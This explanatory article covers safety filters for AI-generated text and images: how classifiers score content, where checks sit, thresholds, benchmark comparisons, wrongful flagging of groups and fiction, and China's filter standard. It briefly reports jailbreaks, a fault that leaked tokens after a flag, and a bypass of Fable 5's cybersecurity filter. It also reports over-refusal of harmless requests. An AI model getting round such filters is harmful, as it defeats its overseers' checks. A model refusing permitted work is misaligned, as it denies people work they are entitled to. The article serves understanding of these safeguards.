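# Safety filters for AI-generated text and images, and the records they keep

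## What a safety filter is

A safety filter, or guardrail, is a check that runs alongside a generative model, a program that produces text or images on request. The filter inspects users' requests, the model's output, or both, and acts when it finds something that a written policy forbids. It may block the request, cut the answer short, pass the request to a less capable model or report the case to a person. The checking has to be automated because of the volume of traffic. People now create 4 billion images a week through ChatGPT and related services, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), and human reviewers could not check each one before the user sees it.

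### From policy to flag

A policy is the written rules that separate allowed content from forbidden content. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, wrote theirs as two lists in *Constitutional Classifiers*. For chemical weapons, the permitted list includes explaining high-school chemistry and the properties of household chemicals, while the restricted list includes acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals and scaling up their production. Most policies are harder to apply to borderline cases. Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, counted the sentence "I will kill you" as violence but acknowledged that it might be unobjectionable in fiction.

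A classifier is a model that scores how likely a piece of content is to break the policy. The score usually runs from 0 to 1, and many classifiers return a separate score for each category of forbidden content. Developers train classifiers on labelled examples, which people write or other models generate. The threshold is the score above which the filter acts, and a flag occurs when a score passes it.

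Filters go wrong in two directions. A false positive is harmless content that the filter flags, and a false negative is forbidden content that it lets through. Two percentages summarise these errors: recall, the share of forbidden content that the filter catches, and precision, the share of its flags that are correct. They can diverge widely. Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, ran 14 freely available filters over 79,331 texts. ShieldGemma, a filter from Google, had the best precision of the group at 82%, yet it missed 55% of the forbidden texts. A filter that seldom raises a false alarm may just be one that seldom flags anything. (Most of the labels in that test came from an automatic toxicity score, so the exact figures deserve some caution.)

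The operator can move the threshold without retraining the classifier. *Bielik Guard* (Wróbel, Kowalski and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a family of Polish-language filters, reports that correcting the threshold alone cut false positives on real user prompts from 1.20% to 0.63%. But recall on a separate set of mostly crime-related prompts fell from 70% to 56%.

An audit trail is a dated record of what went into a filter, the result it gave and what happened next. The operator keeps it so others can check the filter's work later.

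### How a model generates, and where a check can sit

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step, it uses the prompt and the text so far to compute a probability for each possible next token, then picks one and adds it to the text. *From Judgment to Interference* (Li, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) represents an answer as a sequence t₁, t₂, …, tₙ, where each token tᵢ depends only on the prompt and on t₁ to tᵢ₋₁. A check can therefore examine a partial answer and intervene before the model writes the rest. Each step also produces many intermediate numbers inside the model, called activations, which a check can read too.

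Image generators vary more in design. Many start from random noise and refine the whole picture in steps, using the prompt to guide each one. OpenAI's DALL·E 3 was a separate image model, while OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) describes image generation built into the language model. Either way, an unfinished picture is of little use, so checks on images mostly run before and after generation.

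A filter can check the request before the model generates anything. Blocking a request at this point saves computation, but an innocent request can still get a harmful answer. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a user who asks how to buy a tiger in America and a chatbot that suggests stealing one from a zoo. The paper's classifier, built at Meta, rates the question safe and the answer unsafe, in the category of criminal planning.

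A check on the finished output would catch the tiger thief, but Li and colleagues describe a drawback for text. If the service shows the answer while the model is still writing, the user has already read the harmful part by the time the check runs. If the service holds the answer back until then, every user waits, including the great majority who asked for nothing wrong. This is less of a problem for images, since users wait for the complete picture anyway. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes a pipeline in which a monitoring model examines the final image before the user gets it.

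If a filter checks text as the model writes it, the service doesn't have to choose between showing harmful text before it is checked and making the user wait for the whole answer. The output classifier of Sharma and colleagues returns a new score at each token, and the service stops the answer once a score passes the threshold. Li and colleagues trained a similar monitor that came close to the accuracy of whole-answer checking after reading, on average, the first 18% of an answer. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a streaming filter from the Chinese company Alibaba that also checks text token by token, without reprocessing earlier tokens each time.

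The last position is inside the main model. A probe is a very small classifier that reads activations instead of text. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, start from the simplest version, which computes

p = σ(w · a + b)

Here a is the list of activations at the current token, and σ is a function that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The list of weights w and the constant b are learned from labelled examples. The main model has to compute its activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the probe also catches some cases that a text classifier misses, and vice versa.

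Operators combine these positions. Cunningham and colleagues use an exchange classifier, which judges the answer together with the request that led to it. Their checks form a cascade, in which a probe that needs little compute screens all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to a stage that needs more.

### The switch-off test

People often confuse filters with other safeguards: refusals learned in training, instructions in a system prompt, the removal of dangerous material from training data, and watermarks. The way to tell them apart is to ask what remains when someone switches the component off.

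Turning off a filter leaves the main model's abilities and trained behavior unchanged. Sharma and colleagues tested a system on jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to get around a model's safeguards. The system refused more than 95% of them with its classifiers on and 14% with them off.

Trained refusal accounts for the remaining 14%. During training, developers reward a model for declining certain requests, and the resulting behaviour is spread through the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine what it does. It can't be switched off, and removing it takes further training, which produces a different model. The 14% understates how well refusal training works in general, because attackers design jailbreaks to defeat it, and a model refuses bluntly worded forbidden requests far more often.

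Anthropic offers the same model with different filters switched off for different customers. In June 2026 it released Claude Fable 5 to the public with a set of classifiers that it defined as "separate AI systems", and offered the same underlying model to a small group of security organisations as Claude Mythos 5, without the cybersecurity filters. It also planned a programme for biologists that would remove the biology and chemistry filters but keep the cybersecurity ones. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement for the current versions, with one model under two names and strong safeguards on Fable. If refusals were trained into the model instead, a company would have to train several models to vary them by customer and subject.

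A system prompt is text that an operator places ahead of the user's message, such as an instruction to avoid medical advice. Deleting it leaves the main model intact, as removing a filter does, but a system prompt is not a filter because it adds no separate check that produces a score or flag. The same model processes the instruction and generates the answer, so a user who gets the model to ignore its instructions also defeats the safeguard. A language model whose only job is to apply a policy contained in its own prompt is a borderline case. OpenAI runs checks of this sort on image requests before they reach the image model. These checks are filters because switching them off removes a separate verdict.

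The same tools can also filter training data. OpenAI used safety classifiers to reduce harmful material, including sexual content involving minors, in the data for Images 2.5. Because these classifiers ran before training, they cannot respond to a user's request, and switching them off afterward does not change what the model learned.

Watermarks are the easiest to distinguish from safety filters. OpenAI marks its images with SynthID, an invisible signal developed by Google DeepMind, and attaches C2PA metadata, an industry-standard label of origin. If OpenAI turned both off, the same images would reach the same users, but people would lose a way to tell later that a machine made them.

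OpenAI makes the same main distinction. A company overview from October 2025 lists training methods such as "safe completion" and "instruction hierarchy" under one heading, and automated systems and hash-matching under another, guardrails. Hash-matching compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known forbidden files.

### Two requests, from prompt to log

Suppose a chatbot has one classifier on requests and another on answers as the model writes them, both with a threshold of 0.5. (The numbers in this example are invented.) A student asks why bleach takes the colour out of cloth. The service gives the request an identification number and sends the text to the request classifier, which returns 0.03. The main model begins to write, and the answer classifier produces a new score at every token. The score rises to 0.12 around the name of a chlorine compound, then drops back. The student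 reads a normal answer and sees no sign of a filter. If the operator records passes as well as flags, the log gets a dated entry with the identification number, the scores and the result, "allowed".

Another user asks how to scale up production of a restricted chemical. The request classifier returns a score of 0.97, so the request is flagged and the main model never receives it. What the user gets instead depends on the operator. Many services return a refusal. At its launch, Claude Fable 5 passed flagged requests to an older, less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, and notified the user. Software developers who reach a model through a programming interface get a terser reply. *API Issue*, a complaint on OpenAI's developer forum, reproduces the reply to a blocked image request, which contains error code 400, a request ID and a notice that the safety system rejected the request. The developer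 thought the request was harmless and the filter too strict. In such a dispute, the ID lets both sides refer to the same event. The chatbot's log entry for the chemical request contains the score of 0.97 and the result "blocked".

If the second user phrases the question so vaguely that it scores only 0.3, it passes, and three outcomes are possible. First, the main model may decline because of its training, in which case the user sees a refusal but the filter's log shows no flag. Second, the model may start to answer, and the service halts the text when the answer classifier's score rises past 0.5. The halt can fail even when the classifier works. In tests run by Sharma and colleagues, a fault in the surrounding software let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. Third, neither score may pass the threshold, in which case the user receives the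 forbidden answer and the log records it as "allowed", the same as for the question about bleach.

### History

The earliest filters were word lists, which blocked any text containing a listed term. They blocked medical pages along with pornography and missed threats in polite language. Operators of online forums moved on to classifiers such as Google's Perspective API, which scores comments for toxicity. In August 2022, Markov and colleagues described the classifier behind OpenAI's moderation service. It scored text in eight categories: sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment, plus a severe form of each of the first three. Much of their difficulty came from how rare this content was. Self-harm appeared in 0.04% of the user prompts they sampled, and hateful content with threats in 0.017%, so they used the classifier's own scores to pick out likely cases from real traffic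 for people to label. *Advancing Content Moderation* (2024) describes a later version of the service that scores images as well as text.

Meta released Llama Guard in December 2023. Inan and colleagues, who developed it, objected that existing moderation tools treated a user's words and a model's words alike, and that each tool enforced one fixed policy. Llama Guard is a language model with 7 billion parameters that takes the policy as part of its input, so an operator can change the categories without retraining it. It replies "safe" or "unsafe", and the probability of that first token serves as the score. Meta published the weights for others to use and modify, and Google, IBM, NVIDIA, Alibaba and others later released similar models. In 2026, Harsh and colleagues compared 14 such models, which ranged from 110 million to 20 billion parameters. Word lists are still used too, and OpenAI's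 overview of October 2025 includes blocklists among its guardrails.

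## Turning a written policy into a text classifier

Developers can train a classifier on examples labelled according to a written policy, so that its weights encode the rules. Alternatively, the operator can send the policy with each text for the classifier to apply.

### Policies learned in training

Labelled examples traditionally come from people. For Bielik Guard, Wróbel and colleagues recruited more than 1,500 volunteers, who gave over 60,000 ratings to 6,885 Polish texts in five categories: hate, vulgarity, sexual content, crime and self-harm. The volunteers often disagreed, and the developers trained the classifier to predict the share of raters who chose each category. If 66% of raters called a text hateful, the classifier learned to return 0.66 for it instead of a plain yes.

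For the first Llama Guard, Meta's red-teamers labelled about 14,000 prompts and answers under six categories. When the model rates a text unsafe, it adds the code of the category the text violates. Llama Guard 3 uses 14 hazard categories from the industry body MLCommons, including violent crimes, defamation and hate. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) quotes its hate rule, which covers content that "demeans or dehumanizes people on the basis of their sensitive, personal characteristics".

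Llama Guard also resembles the other design, because its prompt contains the list of categories. During training, Meta's researchers removed categories from that list at random. When they removed the category a text violated, they changed the text's label to "safe", which trained the model to use the list. What the model classifies as hate still depends largely on the training examples.

Anthropic's method avoids most of the human labelling. Its developers start from a "constitution", the lists of permitted and restricted content described earlier, and use a language model to write large numbers of requests and answers that fall under each entry. They translate some of these into other languages and rewrite others in the style of known jailbreaks. They also add a fixed set of harmless requests from contractors, so that the classifier learns not to flag ordinary questions. The developers know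 which entry each synthetic example was written for, so they don't need people to label it. But if the model's examples don't match what an entry means, the classifier learns the same mistake.

### Policies supplied with each request

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, a freely available model with versions of 20 and 120 billion parameters, takes the policy as its system prompt and writes out its reasoning about the text before giving a verdict. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, a comparison made in partnership with the chipmaker NVIDIA, prints the policy its testers wrote for this model. The policy defines three terms (a request for harm, a harmful depiction and a benign mention), lists nine kinds of forbidden content and gives six worked examples. In these examples, asking about the deadliest terrorist attacks in history is safe, while asking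 for someone's home address based on their phone number is a violation.

Google's ShieldGemma gets a shorter guideline and answers "Yes" or "No" to whether the text violates it. Google built the model around four categories of harm. Artificial Analysis supplied a broader guideline that covered fraud and cyber abuse, among other things, so the model had to apply rules outside those four categories.

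Both models are decoders, which read from left to right and write their verdict as text. In *GLiGuard*, Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues (2026) objected that this is a slow way to pick from a short list of labels. Their filter is an encoder with 0.3 billion parameters, which reads the whole input at once, in both directions. The input lists the possible labels, each preceded by a special marker, and then gives the text to be judged. After a single pass, the activations at each marker reflect both the label and the text, and a small network turns them into a score for that label. On one processor, GLiGuard took 26 milliseconds to judge a text of 64 tokens, compared with 426 milliseconds for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard.

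The accuracy of the two was close. Researchers usually report it as F1, which combines precision P and recall R:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

GLiGuard averaged 87.7 out of 100 across five sets of prompts, compared with 88.7 for Qwen3Guard and 69.6 for the largest ShieldGemma, which has 27 billion parameters. But GLiGuard gives the operator less freedom than gpt-oss-safeguard. An operator can combine the tasks and labels GLiGuard supports, but Zaratiana and colleagues leave testing it with other sets of rules to future work.

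### How a verdict becomes a score

Before it writes a token, a language model computes a number called a logit for every token it could write. ShieldGemma's score uses only two of them, the logits for "Yes" and "No":

p = e^(z_yes) / (e^(z_yes) + e^(z_no))

This equals σ(z_yes − z_no), where σ is the same function as in the formula for a probe. With invented logits of 2.0 for yes and 0.5 for no, the difference is 1.5 and the score is 0.82, well above the usual threshold of 0.5. GLiGuard uses the same calculation for either-or choices such as safe or unsafe. For harm categories, it applies σ to each label's number separately, so one text can score high for both hate and violence.

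A score of 0.82 can be read as an 82% chance that the text breaks the policy only if the filter is calibrated, meaning that about 82% of the texts with that score do break it. Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *POLY-GUARD*, saw no clear evidence that the token probabilities of guard models can be read this way, and left these probabilities out of their comparison of 19 filters. Bielik Guard's scores instead estimate what share of raters would object.

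Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, trace the problem to training. A filter that learns to predict one verdict token can rely on any phrase that happens to separate the safe examples from the unsafe ones. In one of their examples, the words "credit card details" dominated the verdict, and moving them to another place in the sentence could reverse it. Their own filter turns the question round and asks which label better explains the text:

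s = log p(text | unsafe) − log p(text | safe)

The filter flags text when s is positive. They measured an average gap of 0.088 between the filter's confidence and its accuracy, against 0.138 for Qwen3Guard. That is an improvement, but an operator would still be unwise to treat the score as a literal probability.

The version of gpt-oss-safeguard that Artificial Analysis ran returned only the word "safe" or "unsafe". An operator who finds such a filter too strict must rewrite the policy, because there is no threshold to adjust.

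### What a change of policy costs

Policies change after launch, as Anthropic's did when it rewrote the biology rules for Claude Fable 5. If the classifier learned the old rules in training, the developers need new examples and have to retrain and retest it. Bielik Guard's developers would have to go back to the volunteers to add a sixth category. A constitution reduces this work, because the developers can edit an entry and have the model write new examples, but they still have to retrain and retest the classifier.

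With a supplied policy, the operator edits a paragraph. The cost comes later, as the filter has to process the policy along with every message. The operator also has to find out whether the edit did what it was meant to do, and one experiment gives reason for doubt. Chance and Chang studied slurs that the targeted communities have reclaimed and use among themselves with affection or pride. They added a statement to ShieldGemma's hate-speech policy that reclaimed language is not a violation. The average score of reclaimed uses fell by 0.13, as intended, but the score of derogatory uses fell too, by 0.06. F1 on the task rose from 0.45 to 0.64, the largest gain of any system they tested. Yet they attribute it mainly to lower scores all round, which an operator could have imitated by raising the threshold. (The larger fall for reclaimed uses suggests that the sentence had some of its intended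 effect.)

Chance and Chang class Llama Guard 3 among the systems that nobody can steer this way. That seems too strong for the whole Llama Guard family, because the first version accepts a changed list of categories.

### Fourteen filters on one test

Harsh and colleagues drew their 79,331 texts from four existing collections. RealToxicityPrompts, a set of sentences from the web, supplied 67,521, and BeaverTails, which people had labelled by hand, supplied 11,553. The other 257 came from HarmBench and StrongREJECT, two sets of plainly harmful requests. In all, 54.7% of the texts counted as harmful.

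The 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard had the highest recall, 83.97%. The two largest models ranked near the bottom. The last column below is calculated from the recall, the precision and the number of texts of each kind.

| Filter | Parameters | Recall | Precision | Harmless texts flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3Guard | 4 billion | 84% | 69% | 46% |
| Nemotron Safety | 8 billion | 77% | 75% | 31% |
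| DuoGuard | 0.5 billion | 64% | 76% | 24% |
| ShieldGemma | 2 billion | 45% | 82% | 12% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 12 billion | 33% | 79% | 11% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 20 billion | 25% | 81% | 7% |

Harsh and colleagues conclude that larger models are not safer, having found no meaningful correlation between size and recall across the 14 models. Qwen3Guard labels texts "safe", "controversial" or "unsafe", and it ranked first largely because the researchers counted "controversial" as unsafe, which made it flag a great deal. Had they counted it as safe, the model's recall would have dropped to 46.75%, which would have put it tenth. Its precision would have risen to 89%, and by the same arithmetic it would have flagged only about 7% of the harmless texts.

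The large models also did much better on some kinds of text than on others. Llama Guard 4 caught 92% of the HarmBench requests and 93% of those from StrongREJECT, but only 22% of the harmful web sentences. It missed 88% of profanity, but its policy uses the MLCommons categories, which don't include profanity, so the test counted it as wrong for following its policy. A missing category is a weaker explanation for gpt-oss-safeguard's misses, since the researchers gave it a policy for each category they tested.

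A test made mostly of harmful samples says little about what happens on ordinary traffic, where harmful requests are rare. If π is the share of harmful texts, R the recall and f the share of harmless texts that the filter flags, then

precision = Rπ / (Rπ + f(1 − π))

With Qwen3Guard's figures and π = 0.547, this gives the 69% precision in the table. If only 1% of texts were harmful, precision would be about 2%, or roughly one correct flag in fifty. This forecast is too pessimistic because all the harmless texts in the test came from a collection chosen for studying toxicity, and many were borderline. Precision also depends on the threshold for calling a text harmful. When Harsh and colleagues raised the toxicity score at which a web sentence counted as harmful from 0.3 to 0.7, the harmful share of the test fell from 91% to 24% and Qwen3Guard's precision fell from 97% to 34%, although its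 verdicts had not changed.

Real traffic gives a better idea of how often filters flag harmless text. On 3,000 random prompts from Polish users, Wróbel and colleagues found that the smallest Qwen3Guard, with 0.6 billion parameters, flagged 17.17% of the harmless prompts, and that 11% of its flags were correct. Llama Guard 3 flagged 9.30% of the harmless prompts. Human annotators judged each filter by its own categories, so these errors can't be explained by annotators and filters following different policies, though a filter trained mainly on other languages may do worse in Polish. *Exstill* (2026) also reports frequent false flags from newer models, on a mixture of public benchmarks in six languages. Llama Guard 4 flagged 6.8% of the harmless texts, while gpt-oss-safeguard and two sizes of Qwen3Guard flagged between 17.8% and 29.2%. Both sets of measurements come from developers with their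 own filters to promote.

Artificial Analysis designed its comparison with false alarms in mind. It ran each filter on 7,232 prompts. Of these, 5,083 came from ToxicChat, a record of real conversations with a public chatbot in which about 7% of prompts are toxic. Another 450 came from XSTest, which includes 250 safe questions containing words that usually go with unsafe ones. Artificial Analysis reports recall separately from the share of safe content allowed, and concludes that no single filter is best because different errors matter most for a children's service and a creative-writing tool. Filters can score very differently on such prompts than on plainly harmful ones. *ExpGuard* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that Llama Guard 3 has an F1 of 98.9 on HarmBench and 53.7 on ToxicChat.

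Artificial Analysis weighted its three collections equally in the headline score, so ToxicChat counted for a third of the score even though it supplied 70% of the prompts. Its partner, NVIDIA, had several models in the comparison, but Artificial Analysis says it ran the analysis independently. Neither this comparison nor the one by Harsh and colleagues tested filters on a model's answers.

### Specialist subjects and unfamiliar prompts

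General filters can miss harm that only a specialist would recognise. Choi and colleagues cite a request for ways to obscure high "haircuts" in asset valuations. A haircut is a reduction in an asset's stated value to allow for risk, so the user is asking for help misleading investors or lenders. To test for this, the researchers collected 2,646 technical terms from finance, medicine and law, and had a language model write harmful and harmless prompts around them.

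On the resulting test, WildGuard, a filter from the Allen Institute for AI, had an F1 score of 84.4 for prompts. Llama Guard 3 scored 71.1, ShieldGemma 17.3 and OpenAI's moderation service 0.5. Choi and colleagues' own filter scored 93.3, but they had trained it on prompts made by the same process as the test prompts. When trained without the specialist data, it scored 85.3, about the same as WildGuard.

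The near-zero result reflects OpenAI's policy more than its classifier, because the service looks for categories such as hate, violence and sexual content, which don't include bad financial advice. Some of the labels are also open to dispute. The test's designers labeled a question about betting on both sides of an event at different bookmakers as harmful, while acknowledging that the practice is not always illegal. Three language models voted on the labels. People with banking experience checked the financial ones and agreed closely with the models, but nobody with medical or legal training checked the medical and legal labels.

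Kang and colleagues collected more than 150 policies from social networks, employers, bar associations and regulators, extracted over 1,000 rules, and had language models write texts that broke or respected each one. On these texts, Llama Guard 4 scored an F1 of 83.5 for cybersecurity, 58.5 for finance and 5.3 for rules drawn from the European Union's AI Act. The older Llama Guard 2 scored 47.8 on the AI Act rules, and IBM's Granite Guardian, with 3 billion parameters, scored 90.4 on finance. An operator who picks a filter by its average score could easily end up with one that performs very poorly in the operator's own field.

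Prompts can also be unfamiliar in form. When Wróbel and colleagues altered capital letters, spacing and Polish accents in their test texts, the recall of the smaller Bielik Guard fell from 81% to 62%. Standard benchmarks tend to hide this weakness because developers often train on one part of a collection and test on another. GLiGuard, for instance, was trained on WildGuard's training set, so its score of 87.5 on WildGuard's test set is weaker evidence of how it would perform with new users than the same score on an unrelated collection would be.

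### Who gets flagged wrongly

False positives affect some groups more than others. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2024 test of five commercial moderation services using more than five million queries. OpenAI, Amazon and Microsoft each supplied one service, and Google supplied two, including Perspective. The study found that the services often relied on words for a group, such as "black", to predict hate speech. They flagged too much harmless content about Black, Jewish, Muslim and LGBTQIA+ people, including replies that argued against hate, and missed hateful messages that avoided slurs.

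The worst case was Google's Natural Language service on ToxiGen, a collection of partly machine-written statements. Out of 200 hateful and 200 harmless statements about Jewish people, it marked 385 as toxic. Perspective made the opposite error on ToxiGen as a whole, flagging only 1.2% of the harmless statements but missing 75.4% of the hateful ones. OpenAI's service flagged 5.6% of the harmless statements and missed 33.2% of the hateful ones. Part of the problem was where the thresholds were set, since the services ranked texts from harmless to hateful better than their yes-or-no decisions suggest. An operator could fix that part by moving the threshold, but this won't help when harmless statements about one group score as high as hateful statements about another.

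Newer filters built on language models still do poorly at distinguishing reclaimed slurs from derogatory ones. Chance and Chang tested four moderation systems and four general-purpose models on 300 social media posts, each containing one of three slurs. Members of the communities concerned had labelled each use as reclaimed or derogatory. Agreement with the human majority ranged from −0.10 to 0.30, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and was lowest for the slur reclaimed in Black communities. WildGuard flagged every reclaimed post.

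WildGuard's developers built it for conversations with chatbots, but here it classified free-standing posts. The human labels also rest on information the filter lacks. Annotators were told to assume that the author belonged to the group, which a single post may not reveal. A filter could therefore understand the words as well as anyone and still get the answer wrong, though the effect on people whose posts are removed is the same whatever the cause.

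Dialect raises a similar difficulty. Hartmann and colleagues cite a finding by Sap and colleagues that surface features of African-American English correlated more strongly with hate-speech labels than those of white-aligned English. Human raters show similar biases, and a classifier trained on their labels can learn them. Bias also appears in models' own trained behaviour, not only in separate filters. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) audited that behaviour and found excessive caution on harmless prompts about prominent identity groups and weaker protection against attacks on disabled people.

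Fiction writers are also at risk of having their work flagged, since stories are full of threats and crimes. Mahomed and colleagues had a GPT model write 3,309 synopses of 100 popular American television shows and ran them through OpenAI's moderation service. The service flagged a substantial portion, and some genres much more than others. Lek and colleagues gave the card a fictional owner in one of their credit-card prompts to test whether filters would take account of this or react to the phrase alone. A policy can exempt fiction in one sentence, as Artificial Analysis's does, but the classifier still has to recognise fiction.

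### Whose rules

In China, the state sets many of the rules. In February 2024 the country's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, issued *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, which lists 31 risks in five groups. The first group, violations of "core socialist values", includes inciting subversion of state power, damaging the national image, terrorism and obscenity. Other groups cover discrimination, commercial misconduct and infringing people's rights.

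The document then sets requirements for filters and tests based on these risks. A provider must keep a list of at least 10,000 keywords, with at least 200 for every risk in the first group. Its classifiers must cover all 31 risks. It also needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and when it samples 1,000 of them, at least 90% of the model's answers must pass. Two more banks, of at least 500 questions each, test refusals. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions in the bank it should refuse, and no more than 5% of those in the bank it should answer. The second bank must include some questions on China's political system, history and heroes, so a provider can't pass by having its model refuse to discuss politics at all. A national standard developed from this document, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025.

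An engineer from Anthropic or Meta would recognise all the parts: categories, examples, a classifier, and limits on false positives and false negatives. The technique is not limited to weapons or child abuse, and a classifier learns to spot criticism of a government the same way it learns to spot instructions for a poison. This is the strongest argument for calling filters censorship, by the state in China and by private companies elsewhere.

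The objection to private filters depends partly on whether generated text counts as the user's speech. *Free Speech and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that a rule removing political deepfakes could frustrate the free speech interests of people who make something with AI and post it online. It proposes that platforms apply the same rules to a post whether or not AI helped to make it. Applied to chatbots, that principle would count against a filter that blocks satire the user could lawfully write by hand. The essay also discusses Fisher, who denies that text users generate through a language model is their own speech. On that view, a company that blocks a request is declining to provide a service, not silencing anyone.

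American law gives companies wide freedom to decide what content to refuse. *The Disintegration of Free Speech* (2026) argues that, under current First Amendment doctrine, refusing content is editorial judgment, and a government trying to compel or forbid such refusals would probably lose in court. By the same reasoning, the United States would find it very hard to impose a standard like China's.

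Defenders of filters reply that every provider must set some limits. Even a company that removed all its filters would still have chosen its training data and trained its model to refuse certain requests, and hardly anyone wants a service that produces sexual images of children on request. This is a sound argument for having limits, but it doesn't settle what they should be. It also doesn't account for how much choice users have. Someone who dislikes one American company's policy can try a competitor, or run an open model with a filter like gpt-oss-safeguard and a policy of their own, whereas the Chinese standard requires every public service to screen for the same 31 risks.

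This kind of choice is worth more to users who can see the rules, and filters vary widely in how visible their rules are. Anyone running ShieldGemma can read and edit its policy text. OpenAI's moderation service publishes its categories, but Chance and Chang point out that the boundary between a pass and a flag is not visible. WildGuard reports only whether a request is harmful, without naming the category, so a person whose post it blocks cannot learn which rule they supposedly broke.

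## Thresholds and false alarms

An operator with a policy and a classifier still has to set the threshold. The number of innocent people a low threshold blocks depends largely on how rare the forbidden content is, and it is very rare on a general chatbot.

### A million exchanges

Suppose a filter checks a million exchanges, each made up of a request and its answer, and 100 of them are harmful. These numbers are invented, but a harmful share of 0.01% is not far below the share of threatening hate speech that OpenAI found in its users' prompts. Suppose also that the filter flags 95% of the harmful exchanges (its recall) and 0.1% of the harmless ones (its false-positive rate).

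Of one million exchanges, 100 are harmful, and the filter catches 95 of them. It also flags 0.1% of the 999,900 harmless exchanges, or about 1,000. Only 95 of the roughly 1,095 flags are correct, so the filter's precision is 8.7%. Most flags are wrong despite the low false alarm rate because harmless exchanges outnumber harmful ones by about ten thousand to one.

Catching all 100 harmful exchanges would raise precision only from 8.7% to 9.1%. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.01% would leave about 100 false flags and make nearly half of all flags correct. Whether a precision of 8.7% is good enough depends on what the operator does with a flag. A reviewer can reasonably read a dozen conversations to find one that matters, but an operator that closed accounts after a single flag would wrongly close more than ten for every one it closed correctly.

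The next table shows the same million exchanges at three thresholds, again with invented error rates.

| Threshold | Harmful exchanges caught | Harmless exchanges flagged | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High | 80 | 100 | 44% |
| Middle | 95 | 1,000 | 8.7% |
| Low | 99 | 10,000 | 1% |

Lowering the threshold from high to middle catches 15 more harmful exchanges and adds 900 false alarms, or 60 for each extra catch. Lowering it from middle to low catches only four more and adds 2,250 false alarms for each. The number of false alarms per catch rises because the last few harmful exchanges look the most like ordinary traffic.

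### From messages to sessions

People use chatbots in sessions of many messages, and each message is another chance for a false alarm. If the filter wrongly flags a share f of harmless messages, and its errors are independent of one another, the share of harmless n-message sessions with at least one false alarm is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

With a false alarm rate of f = 0.1% and n = 50 calls, the filter interrupts 4.9% of sessions, or about one in twenty. Agents are interrupted more often because they call the model repeatedly to work through a long task. At the same error rate, an agent that makes 500 calls has a 39% chance of being interrupted at least once.

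False flags tend to cluster in the same sessions. A nursing student who asks about one drug overdose will probably ask about another, and a filter that wrongly flags the first question is likely to flag the second. Suppose a filter wrongly flags 1,000 of a million messages, and those messages make up 20,000 sessions of 50. If the errors were independent, they would affect about 975 sessions. If they came in runs of ten, they would affect only 100 sessions, or 0.5%, but the people in those sessions would find the service close to useless.

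Companies and critics quote several rates that are easy to confuse. In the example, the false-positive rate, which is the share of harmless exchanges that the filter blocks, is 0.1%. The refusal rate, which is the share of all traffic that it blocks, rightly or wrongly, is 0.11%. About 5% of sessions are affected. None of these figures is the filter's precision. The false-positive and refusal rates are close only because harmful exchanges are rare. On the mostly harmful texts that Harsh and colleagues used, a perfect filter would have a refusal rate of 54.7% and a false-positive rate of zero.

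### The argument for blocking widely

In June 2026 Anthropic chose very cautious filter settings for Claude Fable 5. It argued that missing a harmful request may be catastrophic while a false alarm is a nuisance, so the filter should block many requests that are probably harmless.

The argument compares average costs. Let p be the chance that an exchange is harmful, M the cost of letting a harmful exchange through, and A the cost of stopping a harmless one. Allowing the exchange costs pM on average, and blocking it costs (1 − p)A. Blocking is cheaper when

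p > A / (A + M)

If a miss is 10,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the operator should block anything with more than about a 0.01% chance of being harmful. The worse a miss is relative to a false alarm, the lower this cutoff falls, with no natural limit. At the middle threshold in the table, the filter passes about 999,000 exchanges, of which five are harmful, so each has a 0.0005% chance of being harmful. If a miss is more than about 200,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the operator should block those too, which means closing the service. Anyone who uses this argument to defend a filter therefore needs at least a rough estimate of how bad each error is, and can't treat a catastrophe as infinitely bad.

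The evidence that a miss could be catastrophic is strongest in biology. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports company assessments showing that Fable 5 could give someone developing a biological weapon abilities they could not find anywhere else. It also cites the US intelligence agencies' view that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. At launch, Anthropic described a test in which its models outperformed specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell, a task from gene-therapy research. This is only one step in gene therapy and is far from making a weapon, but the possible harm is so large that even a small probability of it matters a lot.

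One objection is that M is an average over all misses, and most misses give the user nothing new. In June 2026, researchers at Amazon found a way past Fable 5's cybersecurity filter and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tested could produce the same demonstration. By that account the miss did almost no harm, but Anthropic still trained a new classifier to block the technique and accepted more false flags on routine coding.

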